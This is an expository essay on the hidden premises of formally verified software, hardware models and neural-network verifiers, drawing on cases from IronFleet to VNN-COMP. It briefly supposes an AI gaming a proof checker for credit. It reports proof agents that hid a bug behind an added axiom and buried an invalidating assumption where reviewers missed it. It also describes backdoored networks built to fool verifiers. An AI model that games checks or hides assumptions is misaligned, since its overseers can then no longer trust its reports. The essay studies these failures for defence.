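For one of the specification bugs, Fonseca and colleagues deliberately changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that discards repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification left this out and that their definition of correctness didn't require it, and they added a comment to the source code to make this clear. Fonseca's team then built a tool that plants such errors automatically by switching off conditions, updates or whole statements. If the altered program still passes verification,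 the specification may be missing something.

The faulty interface code was usually only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base, so testing it thoroughly is practical. The team built a toolkit that repeats and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short and returns spurious errors. The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its shim layer. Its developers had proved that every message fits in a packet.

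Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier from their study, so the concentration of bugs at the interface partly reflects where they looked. The comparison with unverified systems is also weaker than it seems. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected on a system safety mailing list that verified software should be compared with software checked by other techniques at the same cost. A team that spent as much on testing as Verdi's developers spent on proof might also have removed most of the protocol bugs. The study can't rule this out, although finding no protocol bugs in eight months of searching is still impressive.

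### False proofs that a checker accepted

Two of the three tool bugs in IronFleet could make the verification framework accept an incorrect program. These errors are worse than a crash in the shim layer because they cast doubt on the theorem itself. In 2026 people found such errors in Lean too.

On 25 July somebody published a repository that claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. According to a notice on the security site Openwall (2026), Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did Nanoda, an independently written checker. Three days later a programmer traced the disproof to a bug in the kernel. The exploit works with Lean's strictest kernel setting, uses none of the known shortcuts for skipping a proof, and depends on no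 extra axioms, so the usual warning signs are absent.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another Lean bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The security firm used it to make an invalid few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear to have been checked.

In both cases somebody built the false proof deliberately, which fits the view that checker bugs rarely affect honest work. These bugs matter more when nobody can vouch for the author. Openwall's notice warns that a project could inherit a false theorem from a malicious library. An AI system that gets credit for every accepted proof might also find a way to get a false one accepted, and the Collatz case shows that a second checker won't always catch it.

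### Comparing a model with the real program

Many proofs are about a model of a program, written in the proof checker's language, while people run a separate, faster program. Applying the proof to the faster program means assuming that the two behave alike. Differential testing checks this assumption by running both on the same inputs and comparing their outputs.

1. Someone writes the model in a form that a computer can run.
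2. A generator produces a random input.
3. A test program gives the same input to the model and to the production code.
4. It compares the two outputs.
5. If they differ, a person or an AI agent works out which one is wrong and corrects it, and the testing resumes.

Amazon used this approach to develop Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. An input is a set of rules with a request, and the output is a decision to allow or deny the request. Amazon's engineers reported in 2024 that they had found four bugs while proving properties of Cedar. Random testing found 21 more, partly by comparing the production code with the model and partly by checking stated properties of code that had no model. The two methods examined different things, so their bug counts can't be compared directly. But the engineers would have missed the bugs found by testing if they had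 only proved the model correct and assumed that the production code matched it.

A larger example is CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has no precise written definition, so a model can only be compared with CPython itself. They had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026 the reviewers had accepted 4,071 functions, and the project had covered about 16% of CPython.

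One of these functions counts the values in a range, such as the numbers from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3. When the step is positive, CPython subtracts the starting value and 1 from the end value, divides by the step, drops any remainder and adds 1. In this example, it computes 9/3 + 1 = 4, for the values 0, 3, 6 and 9. If an agent forgot to subtract the 1, its copy would compute 10/3 + 1, which also gives 4 after dropping the remainder. But with an end value of 9, CPython gives 3 and the faulty copy gives 4. The results differ only when the distance between the starting and end values is an exact multiple of the step.

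Whether testing exposes this mistake depends on how the generator picks its numbers. If it draws steps evenly from 1 to 10 and uses a wide spread of distances, about 29% of inputs reveal the mistake. If it draws steps evenly from 1 to a billion, only about one input in 47 million does, so tens of thousands of tests would almost certainly miss it.

Agreement also doesn't mean either version is right, because a faithful copy includes the original's mistakes. Andrews and Zhang found those mistakes through the proofs, which required the agents to state what each function does in every edge case. The project produced 418 bug reports about CPython. Most are minor, but about 55 describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

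The same technique works between two ordinary programs. The verification company Runtime Verification rewrote some C parsing code in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and fed identical inputs to both versions. One mismatch led its engineers to a defect in the calculation of a buffer's size. The calculation multiplies an image's width, height and bits per pixel, then divides by 8. In 32-bit signed arithmetic, the product can't exceed about 2.1 billion. For an image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels at 32 bits each, the product is 3.2 billion, even though the final answer, 400 million bytes, would fit. After the engineers fixed a porting mistake, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 inputs.

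### How much a clean run is worth

Some tests of verified software find no bugs. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an AI agent write an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V processors. The agent proved its core correct in Rocq, and another tool translated that core into C++. Fang and Xiong then fuzzed the finished program for 12 hours on 98.2 million inputs, and it never crashed or hung.

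The guarantee assumes that the translation into C++ preserves the program's behaviour, and the fuzzing hardly tests this. If the tool had turned a subtraction into an addition, the interpreter would have given wrong answers without crashing. The project's 265 instruction tests do check answers, but there are fewer than six per instruction, and a language model wrote them. Running the Rocq definitions and the C++ code on the same millions of inputs and comparing the results would be more informative.

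The number of runs can also be a misleading measure of how thorough the testing was. The overflow in Lean's runtime occurs only if the claimed size is one of the 24 largest of the 2⁶⁴ possible values. If the fuzzers had drawn sizes evenly at random, 105 million runs would have had about one chance in seven billion of hitting it. They found it because fuzzers are designed to try extreme values. A fuzzer that starts afresh on every run would be just as unlikely to reach a state like the one that crashed Verdi's leader, which took half a million missed requests to reach, and Fonseca and colleagues' own toolkit doesn't detect that bug. Testing that finds no bugs is therefore evidence about the kinds of failure the testers thought to provoke, but only weak evidence about the rest of the boundary.

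Knowing which parts of a system are proved and which are assumed saves testers a great deal of work. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines but rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics, so testers can focus on about 1/250 as many lines. Fuzzing Signal for crashes would be a poor way to test the processor semantics, though. If the semantics describe an instruction wrongly, Lean will still accept the proof, and the mistake will show only when someone compares the semantics with a real chip.

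## Testing models of processors

Every proof about machine code relies on a formal processor model, which defines exactly what each instruction does to memory and to the processor's registers (its small internal stores for numbers). Arm's compare instruction, for example, lets a program check whether two numbers are equal. Under Arm's definition, the processor inverts every bit of the second number, adds the first number and 1, and records facts about the sum in four one-bit flags. If both numbers are 5 and the registers are 32 bits wide, the sum is 4,294,967,290 + 5 + 1 = 2³². Its lowest 32 bits are all zero, so the processor sets the "zero" flag, and a later instruction can branch on it. If a model got the flag wrong, someone could write a valid proof that a program takes one branch when it takes the other on every real chip.

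A proof about an operating system needs a bigger model that includes interrupts, address translation and the switch between privileged and ordinary modes. These parts are harder to define and test.

### Arm's specification

*Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project at Arm to turn the company's manuals into a model that a computer can run. The manuals for its application processors and microcontrollers came to over 6,000 pages, with more than 50,000 lines of pseudocode, the informal programming notation Arm uses to define instructions. Cleaning up the pseudocode changed about 12% of its lines. Some rules existed only in English, scattered through the text, including the basic cycle in which a processor fetches an instruction, executes it and moves on to the next.

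Outside researchers had already tested smaller models on real chips. In 2010 Fox and Myreen, at Cambridge, connected a model of an earlier Arm architecture to development boards and automatically compared the model's results with the boards' results. By Reid's count they ran 281,307 tests, which covered the ordinary integer instructions on three processors. Reid's team could go further because it had access to Arm's internal material.

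They started with Arm's conformance suite, a set of programs that each test a rule of the architecture and print PASSED or FAILED. They had more than 11,000 programs for 64-bit application processors, which together execute about 2.5 billion instructions. The model ran at about 5,000 instructions per second, so running them all would take nearly six days on one machine. The model passed every test of ordinary instructions and at least 98% of the tests in each area of system behaviour. These figures exclude tests of debugging features and of several processors working together, which make up just under half of the suite.

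One test failed because Arm's English text and its pseudocode disagreed about a rule. The test originally followed the pseudocode, but Arm's simulator followed the English, and someone who noticed the mismatch changed the test to match the simulator. When Reid's team asked the architects, they learned that the pseudocode was right. The English text, the simulator and the changed test had all agreed on the wrong answer, which is a good reason to check where each source came from before counting it as independent evidence.

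Hand-written tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so the team also used differential testing, running random sequences of instructions on the model and on Arm's simulator. This exposed an error in the definition of an instruction that reports whether a program may access a given memory location.

A third method, bounded model checking, compares the model with a processor's circuit design. A solver searches for starting values that make the two disagree within a limited number of steps. Reid's team used this method on five processors then in development, mainly to check ordinary instructions. They found no error in the published specification, but they did find that they had misunderstood a rule about instructions whose effects Arm deliberately leaves unpredictable. Ordinary tests had missed the mistake because it is very hard to write a useful test for an instruction that may do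 almost anything.

These comparisons all check what happens in particular situations, so they are less suited to finding out whether the rules together permit something that should never happen. Reid makes this point about specifications in general in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, and describes collecting statements about security and exceptions that should hold everywhere from the manual's English prose, then checking the formal definitions against those statements. Reid (2017), in *Who guards the guards?*, reports twelve bugs, two of them security bugs, in the microcontroller specification, which Arm had already tested extensively. Arm fixed all twelve. Comparing the model with a chip could easily miss errors like these, because a chip built to a faulty specification has the same fault.

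### Litmus tests for shared memory

Reid's model leaves out memory ordering, the rules for when one processor core's writes become visible to another. Suppose that *x* and *y* both start at 0. Core A writes 1 to *x* and then reads *y*, while core B writes 1 to *y* and then reads *x*. If the four steps happened one at a time, at least one core would read 1, since whichever core wrote second would read after both writes. The rules on an ordinary x86 computer allow both cores to read 0, because each core puts its write in a private buffer and may read before the write reaches shared memory. A lock built on this pattern could let both cores acquire it at once.

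Researchers call small programs like this litmus tests. They run each one many times, because an unusual result may need precise timing, and compare the results with those the model allows. A result outside the allowed set means that the model or the chip is wrong. In 2014 Jade Alglave, Luc Maranget and Michael Tautschnig reported that their litmus tests on Arm chips had revealed a behaviour that Arm later acknowledged as a bug. A core that read the same location twice could get the new value first and the old value second.

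A proof is also not invalidated if the model allows a result that nobody has seen. The proof then covers more than it needs to, and a later chip might produce that result.

### The Sail model of RISC-V

RISC-V is an instruction set that any company may implement. Its standards body, RISC-V International, has adopted a formal model written in Sail, a language for describing processors. Software can translate the model into Rocq or Lean for use in proofs, or into a simulator.

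The Sail model also supplies the expected answers for RISC-V's official tests (Gunton, 2026, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*). SP1 Hypercube executes RISC-V programs and produces cryptographic evidence that it executed them correctly. Two teams had proved in Lean that its rules for 62 kinds of instruction agree with the Sail model. SP1 Hypercube then passed 62 of the 64 official tests. One of the failed tests was for an instruction that SP1 has never implemented, and the other was for a jump instruction covered by the proofs.

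The jump should add two numbers, set the lowest bit of the sum to zero, and go to the resulting address. SP1 skips the middle step and requires the raw sum to be a multiple of 4. If the sum is 1001, a RISC-V chip jumps to 1000, while SP1 rejects the execution. The theorem about this instruction assumed that the raw sum is a multiple of 4, which excludes every case where the bug appears. Gunton thinks the practical effect may be small, since compilers almost never produce such jumps. Still, anyone who read only the announcement would have thought the proof covered these jumps.

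### The xv6 proof

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) presents a much larger proof on the Sail model. It verifies xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching, whose 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 instructions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the approach, and Claude agents wrote the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, including generated material. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers.

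The theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. It also covers boot code, address translation and devices that write to memory by themselves (DMA), all of which seL4's developers take on trust. For this, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to model a whole computer. They took eight processor cores from Sail and added their own models of shared memory, serial ports, a disk controller, an interrupt controller and power failures. The cores advance in steps smaller than an instruction, so the proof has to hold even if one core changes a page table (the kernel's map from programs' addresses to physical memory) while another is halfway through reading it.

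There are too many possible interleavings to check one by one, so the proof uses a logic of ownership, in which code may change a memory location only if the proof shows that the code owns it. Suppose two cores each add 1 to a shared counter that holds 7. If both read 7 before either writes, both write 8 and one addition is lost. In xv6 a lock protects such a counter, and code gains ownership of the counter only by acquiring the lock. While the code holds the lock, the proof can treat reading, adding and writing as if no other core were running.

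Several guarantees follow from this. Programs can't corrupt the kernel's memory, and the file system stays consistent if the power fails at any moment. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that there will be any output, and it doesn't rule out data leaking from one process to another.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 13 bugs in the process: ten in the kernel, one in xv6's text-search program, one in the Sail model, and one in the software that translates Sail into Lean. In one kernel bug, two routines wrote to the serial port under different locks. The agents had proved each routine correct separately, but the logic did not allow both to own the same port. In practice, the two routines could have overfilled the port's buffer.

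Two other kernel bugs came from an unwritten assumption that a RISC-V computer behaves like QEMU, a program that emulates a computer. xv6's developers had tested the kernel only on QEMU. Under the RISC-V standard, a processor starts in a mode where the kernel must record which pages of memory programs have used. QEMU starts in a mode where the hardware does this, so nobody had noticed that xv6 never switched that mode on. The standard also lets a core keep executing old copies of instructions after new ones have replaced them in memory. xv6 left out the instruction that discards those copies, so a new program could have run fragments of an earlier one.

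The bug in the Sail model also involved the record of used pages. It required two cores and an unlucky order of events.

1. Core A reads a page-table entry and prepares to mark it as used.
2. Core B clears the entry, because the kernel wants to free that page.
3. Core A writes back its old copy with the mark added, which restores the entry.

A program could then keep using memory that the kernel had taken away. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the problem when they couldn't finish proving that page tables stay consistent, and Sail's developers agreed that it was a mistake. The model allowed something that correct hardware doesn't do, and people tend to notice that kind of error because it gets in the way of the proof. It is more dangerous for a model to forbid something that real hardware does, because the proof then goes through without trouble and only a comparison with actual machines can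 expose the mistake.

### Tests of the xv6 machine model

To look for errors of this second kind, Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 short test programs, each leaving its results in a 4 KB page of memory. They ran them on QEMU, on a StarFive RISC-V board, and on a simulation of an open processor design called CVA6. For each page they observed, an agent had to prove in Rocq that the model could produce the same page. When cores raced, the proof had to supply an order of events that leads to the observed result. A test also passes if it uses an operation that the model leaves undefined, which is acceptable because the main theorem shows that xv6 never uses such operations.

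The comparison found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, such as a feature that QEMU reports and the model lacks, but some involved behaviour that a kernel depends on.

| What the tests revealed | What the model had assumed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU's disk can carry out requests out of order | it carries them out in order | the disk model and the disk driver's proof |
| a core can read an old value after another core's write | every core sees each write at once | the memory model |
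| QEMU can keep an address translation that the model discards | a translation cache (TLB) with 64 fixed slots | nothing |
| on the board, cores other than the first can use their timer registers | only the first core can | nothing; Sail's developers chose this limit |

The second row came from litmus-style tests in QEMU. These ran on an x86 machine and picked up that machine's buffered writes. The new model allows delayed writes and also lets a core perform reads out of order.

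The third row leaves a small gap in the theorem. The model's cache has only one possible slot for each page, so if pages 5 and 69 share a slot, using page 69 removes the translation for page 5. A real chip with a different design might keep both. If a kernel changed page 5's entry without clearing the cache, the model could use the new entry where the chip would still use the old one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say the Sail model should ideally allow a wider range of caches, but they left that for others.

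The disk and serial-port models were tested only against QEMU, a software emulator, and not against physical devices. The RISC-V standard also lets a core's writes become visible to other cores out of order, which the proof's memory model doesn't allow, so a chip can follow the standard without being covered by the proof. xv6 may have all the ordering instructions it needs on such a chip, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

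The trusted base consists of the Sail model and its translation into Rocq, the models of memory, devices and power, the Rocq checker, the Rocq command that lists a theorem's axioms, and a Python script that copies the kernel's bytes into Rocq. The statement of the console theorem depends on about 21,000 lines of translated Sail and 4,600 lines of other definitions, about 3,000 of which describe memory and devices. That is a lot to read, but it is about a sixtieth the size of the proof.

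Someone still has to read a proof's assumptions. An agent that couldn't prove a routine correct once added an axiom that hid a bug. Such an axiom is easy to catch because Rocq can list the axioms a theorem uses. Another problem was harder to spot. An early theorem about surviving crashes assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot, which made the theorem worthless. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

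Correcting a premise now takes little time. The fix to the Sail model came with other updates, and repairing the proofs after all these changes took 10.9 hours of agent time.

This evidence is about RISC-V, but most PCs and servers use x86, which Leip describes as notably harder to model. The RISC-V proofs by Anthropic and Theorem don't provide evidence about x86 either, and the bugs they exposed were in software libraries, not in x86 chips.

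### Leaks through timing

An instruction model describes the values a program computes, but not how long it takes or what it leaves in the processor's caches. Attackers can use both to learn secrets. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside a list, reads the value there, and uses that value as the address of a second read. If the position is past the end of the list, the program should read nothing. To save time, many processors predict that the check will pass and start both reads before it finishes. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but the second read has already changed the cache in a way that depends on the value past the end of the list. This is one form of the Spectre attack, which became public in 2018.

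In 2022 Oleksii Oleksenko and colleagues published Revizor, a tool that tests chips for such leaks without any knowledge of their internal design.

1. The tester writes a leakage model, which defines what an observer may learn. It might allow the observer to learn every address that the program is supposed to use.
2. Revizor generates a random program and many inputs for it.
3. It uses the leakage model to find inputs that should look identical to the observer.
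4. It runs the program on the chip with each of these inputs and measures the state of the cache.
5. If the measurements differ consistently, the chip leaks more than the leakage model allows.

On Intel processors, Revizor rediscovered Spectre and two other known families of attack, and found several new variants. In 2025 Oleksenko and colleagues extended the method to leaks between programs, kernels and virtual machines. They tested six x86 processors and found four new leaks.

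Testers can check the premise that a chip leaks nothing beyond a stated model, and they have often found it false. As with fuzzing, finding no violation is weaker evidence than finding one. Revizor checks only the traces it can measure, so it could miss a leak through the chip's power consumption, for example.

### Faults in working chips

Proofs also assume that a processor does the same thing every time, but some chips don't. A defective core may occasionally multiply two numbers incorrectly without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Unlike rounding error, which is part of a chip's design, it can affect one chip and not another of the same model. A 2023 study of more than a million processors at the Chinese company Alibaba found that 3.61 in every 10,000 produced silent errors. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 processors would have a more than 97% chance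 of containing at least one that does. Operators can regularly test for defective processors, or repeat important calculations on a different chip.

Row-hammer, the attack that changes memory cells without writing to them, produces faults on purpose. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used it to flip eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor. Most large AI models run on graphics processors. One flipped bit was enough to reduce an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

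A single bit can do this because five bits hold an exponent in the 16-bit number format that many neural networks use. Flipping the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and everything computed from it goes wrong. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and the researchers recommended switching it on, although it slowed some AI workloads by up to 10%.

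An operator can measure how often random errors occur and include that rate in a safety argument's bound on the probability of failure. This doesn't work for row-hammer, because an attacker chooses which memory to target and can keep trying.

### Physical access to the chip

Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the owner of the machine that processes it. The processor encrypts its memory and signs a statement, called an attestation, about which software it is running. A hospital could check the attestation before sending patient records to a rented server.

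In October 2025, researchers led by a group at Georgia Tech published an attack on such systems called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. From that traffic they recovered secret keys from both Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign attestations. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can produce a valid attestation for software that isn't running, or isn't protected. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's confidential computing for AI workloads, which relies on the processor's attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, so the absence of tampering was already a stated premise.

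How much physical tampering matters depends on who has the machine. A cloud company that guards its buildings can offer reasonable evidence that no customer has attached a device to a server. Some proposals for governing AI would use secure chips to certify to an outside inspector which model is running, or to block any program that lacks a safety proof. Tampering is harder to rule out in these cases, because the party under inspection would own the chips and have plenty of time, and perhaps a strong reason, to open the servers. An inspector who receives a valid attestation would still need seals, cameras or visits to know that it came from an untouched machine.

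## Proofs about neural networks and the arithmetic that runs them

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network meets a requirement for every input in some region. The usual requirement is robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a given one. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits, each pixel's brightness is a number from 0 to 1, and the network labels a certain image as a 3. A robustness proof with ε = 0.1 shows that the label stays 3 as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.1. The proof covers only variations of that image, so each new image needs a separate proof. It also doesn't establish whether small changes to pixels are what people should worry about.

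The network computes a score for each label and picks the highest. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and often replaces a negative total with zero. Most leading verifiers calculate, layer by layer, a range for each neuron's value over the whole region. If the score for 3 must lie between 5 and 8 and every other score stays below 4, the label can't change. If the ranges overlap, the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and checks each one. A complete verifier should eventually find either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region that gets a different label. An incomplete verifier is usually faster but sometimes finds neither.

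### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

These calculations usually describe a network that computes with exact real numbers. A network running on a computer uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant bits and round off the rest. Double precision keeps 53 bits, so it can't represent odd numbers above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵). The sum 10¹⁶ + 1 therefore rounds to 10¹⁶, and (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0 instead of 1. If the computer subtracts first, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives the correct answer. The main machine-learning libraries use 32-bit numbers by default, which keep only 24 significant bits, so the first whole number they can't represent is 16,777,217.

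Users often have no control over the order of the additions. A neuron may add thousands of products, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among many parallel units before combining the partial sums. Different chips and libraries group the terms differently, and on some systems the grouping changes from one run to the next. Libraries also use faster algorithms, such as Winograd convolution, that multiply and add different numbers but would give the same result in exact arithmetic. One set of weights can therefore produce many slightly different functions, and a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic doesn't strictly apply to any of them.

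Rounding can break properties that are obvious in exact arithmetic. The function SoftSign, *x*/(|*x*| + 1), never decreases as *x* grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version sometimes does. When *x* goes from 15 to about 15.000003, the result falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. This happens because 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, so adding 1 to the larger input rounds the denominator up enough to lower the result.

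### Images that break a robustness claim

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether errors this small can overturn a verifier's result. They trained a small four-layer network on MNIST (handwritten digits), with ε set to 0.1, and another on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with ε set to 2/255. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial optimisation solver. They attacked each image in three steps.

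1. They dimmed the image until MIPVerify only just reported it as robust.
2. They used the verifier to find the altered image that came closest to changing the label.
3. They nudged its pixels at random by up to two ten-millionths at a time, staying within ε, until rounding in the real network changed the label.

They tried 32 images from each of the two datasets with five ways of running the network in PyTorch, a widely used library, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

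| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd version, which has the largest rounding errors, failed most often. The researchers had dimmed every image to the point where the slightest error mattered, so the overall failure rate of 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of robustness proofs are false. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so its looser bounds gave some protection against false proofs. Jia and Rinard could still get false proofs from CROWN when they designed the network themselves.

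### Networks designed to fool a verifier

Someone who chooses the weights can do much more damage. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network around a neuron that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a huge number such as 10¹⁷. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solvers used by the verifier, MIPVerify, lost the 1 to rounding and got 0. The neuron therefore works as a switch that can turn on in the deployed network but stays off in the verifier's calculation. The researchers tried 8,500 settings with three solvers, and the verifier gave the wrong answer every time.

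They then used the switch to hide a backdoor in an MNIST network. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, which it never is in the MNIST images, the network changes its answer to the next digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can brighten that pixel enough to trigger the backdoor on any image. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were open to attack, the same as for the original network, although the correct figure was 100%.

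An inspector might notice a weight of 10¹⁷, but an attacker can spread it over many layers. When Zombori and colleagues split ω = 2⁵⁴ over 50 layers, the weights averaged about 2, and all three solvers still missed the backdoor in more than 95% of trials. They also found a simple defence: change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two large terms then no longer cancel, and the remainder is much larger than the 1. The backdoor either stays off permanently or becomes detectable by the verifier, with roughly equal probability, and the network's accuracy doesn't suffer. They suspect that other numerical attacks would get round this defence.

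More careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't solve the problem either. Some verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes their results reliable for the network computed in exact arithmetic. Researchers have still built networks that these verifiers get wrong, because the networks behave normally in one deployment environment and flip their answers in another. For example, the result of a neuron that computes (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ could depend on the order in which a machine adds the terms, and no analysis based on exact arithmetic would show the difference.

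Murray, who had earlier examined seL4's premises with van Oorschot, found the same weakness in a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions (*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, 2026). The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between two scores can shrink as the input moves. If the winning score leads by 2 and the gap shrinks by at most 5 per unit of distance, moving the input by up to 0.3 cannot change the label, because the gap shrinks by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

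Murray searched for false certificates on test images for three ordinary image networks and found none at the usual values of ε. They appeared only when ε was about two millionths or less. Murray then tampered with the digit network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. The network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%. In exact arithmetic the tampering has almost no effect, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors that can exceed the differences between scores. Murray found 24 test images with false certificates on this network, and similar tampering produced 204 on a network for pictures of clothing and 370 on one for CIFAR-10. The search could have missed other false certificates.

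Rounding therefore seems a small risk at the distances people care about if the network's owner trained it normally, but it is a serious risk for an inspector who has to certify somebody else's network.

### False proofs from faulty verifiers

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. Other programs can recheck a Lean proof, but most neural network verifiers only report a verdict, so the whole verifier is part of the trusted computing base. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, has checked the tools' answers mainly by comparing them with one another. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every question about a set of vision transformers (networks that process an image in patches), and no other tool could find a counterexample. Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

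*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on questions with known answers. Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify a few chosen inputs but classify nearby inputs correctly, so that the usual searches for counterexamples would fail. This produced 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier has a bug if it reports a proof for a question that has one of these counterexamples.

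Three of the four tested verifiers gave false proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29 of 30 questions about three networks. Two others, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on networks with average pooling, a step that replaces each small window of numbers with its average. With one choice of settings, each gave false proofs for all ten questions about two such networks, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error. Both use the same software library, which wrongly treated each window as starting where the previous one ends. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

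The competition now uses questions of this kind, including a set described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The new tool Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug, and NeuralSAT 94 times. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once and correctly settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no such errors. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

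Rounding also affects the scoring. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network in a fixed version of a standard program. If the output breaks the requirement only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample keeps its points, but they don't penalise a rival that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases have no answer that holds for every implementation. They eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

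### What it costs to account for rounding

One remedy is to bound every rounding error and demand that much extra margin. Murray's new certifier approves an input only if, for every competing label,

*m* − *L*ε − (*E*₁ + *E*₂) > 0

Here *m* is the winning score's lead in the deployed network, and *L* is the limit on how fast that lead can shrink in exact arithmetic. *E*₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original input, and *E*₂ bounds it at every input within ε. In the earlier example, *E*₁ and *E*₂ must total less than 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The bounds hold for any order of addition. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

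However, it also rejects some inputs that the exact-arithmetic check accepts. Murray can recover some of these inputs by also running the network in double precision and measuring how much the two versions differ.

| Test set | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, rounding bounded | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
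| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, because its bounds are useful only if the number of terms in a sum, multiplied by the largest relative error of one operation, is far below 1. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 terms, so the product is 3,072 × 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.0002, in 32-bit arithmetic, but 3,072 × 2⁻¹¹, or 1.5, in 16-bit arithmetic. 16-bit networks may still behave correctly, but worst-case bounds can't prove it. The method also handles only fully connected layers. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

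Another approach is to verify the program that will run. Manino and colleagues collected 912 examples of neural network code in C and gave them to eight general-purpose software verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the examples and wrong on 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. This approach also requires an assumption about the C math library, because functions such as the hyperbolic tangent can round differently between versions.

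Engineers could instead fix the order of execution, which would remove that source of variation between machines. The verifier would still have to follow the same order and model the rounding at each step. Zombori and colleagues point out that the result would hold for only one implementation. An operator who changed chips or updated a library might need a new proof. Fixing the order would also probably lose some of the speed that comes from letting the hardware choose it.

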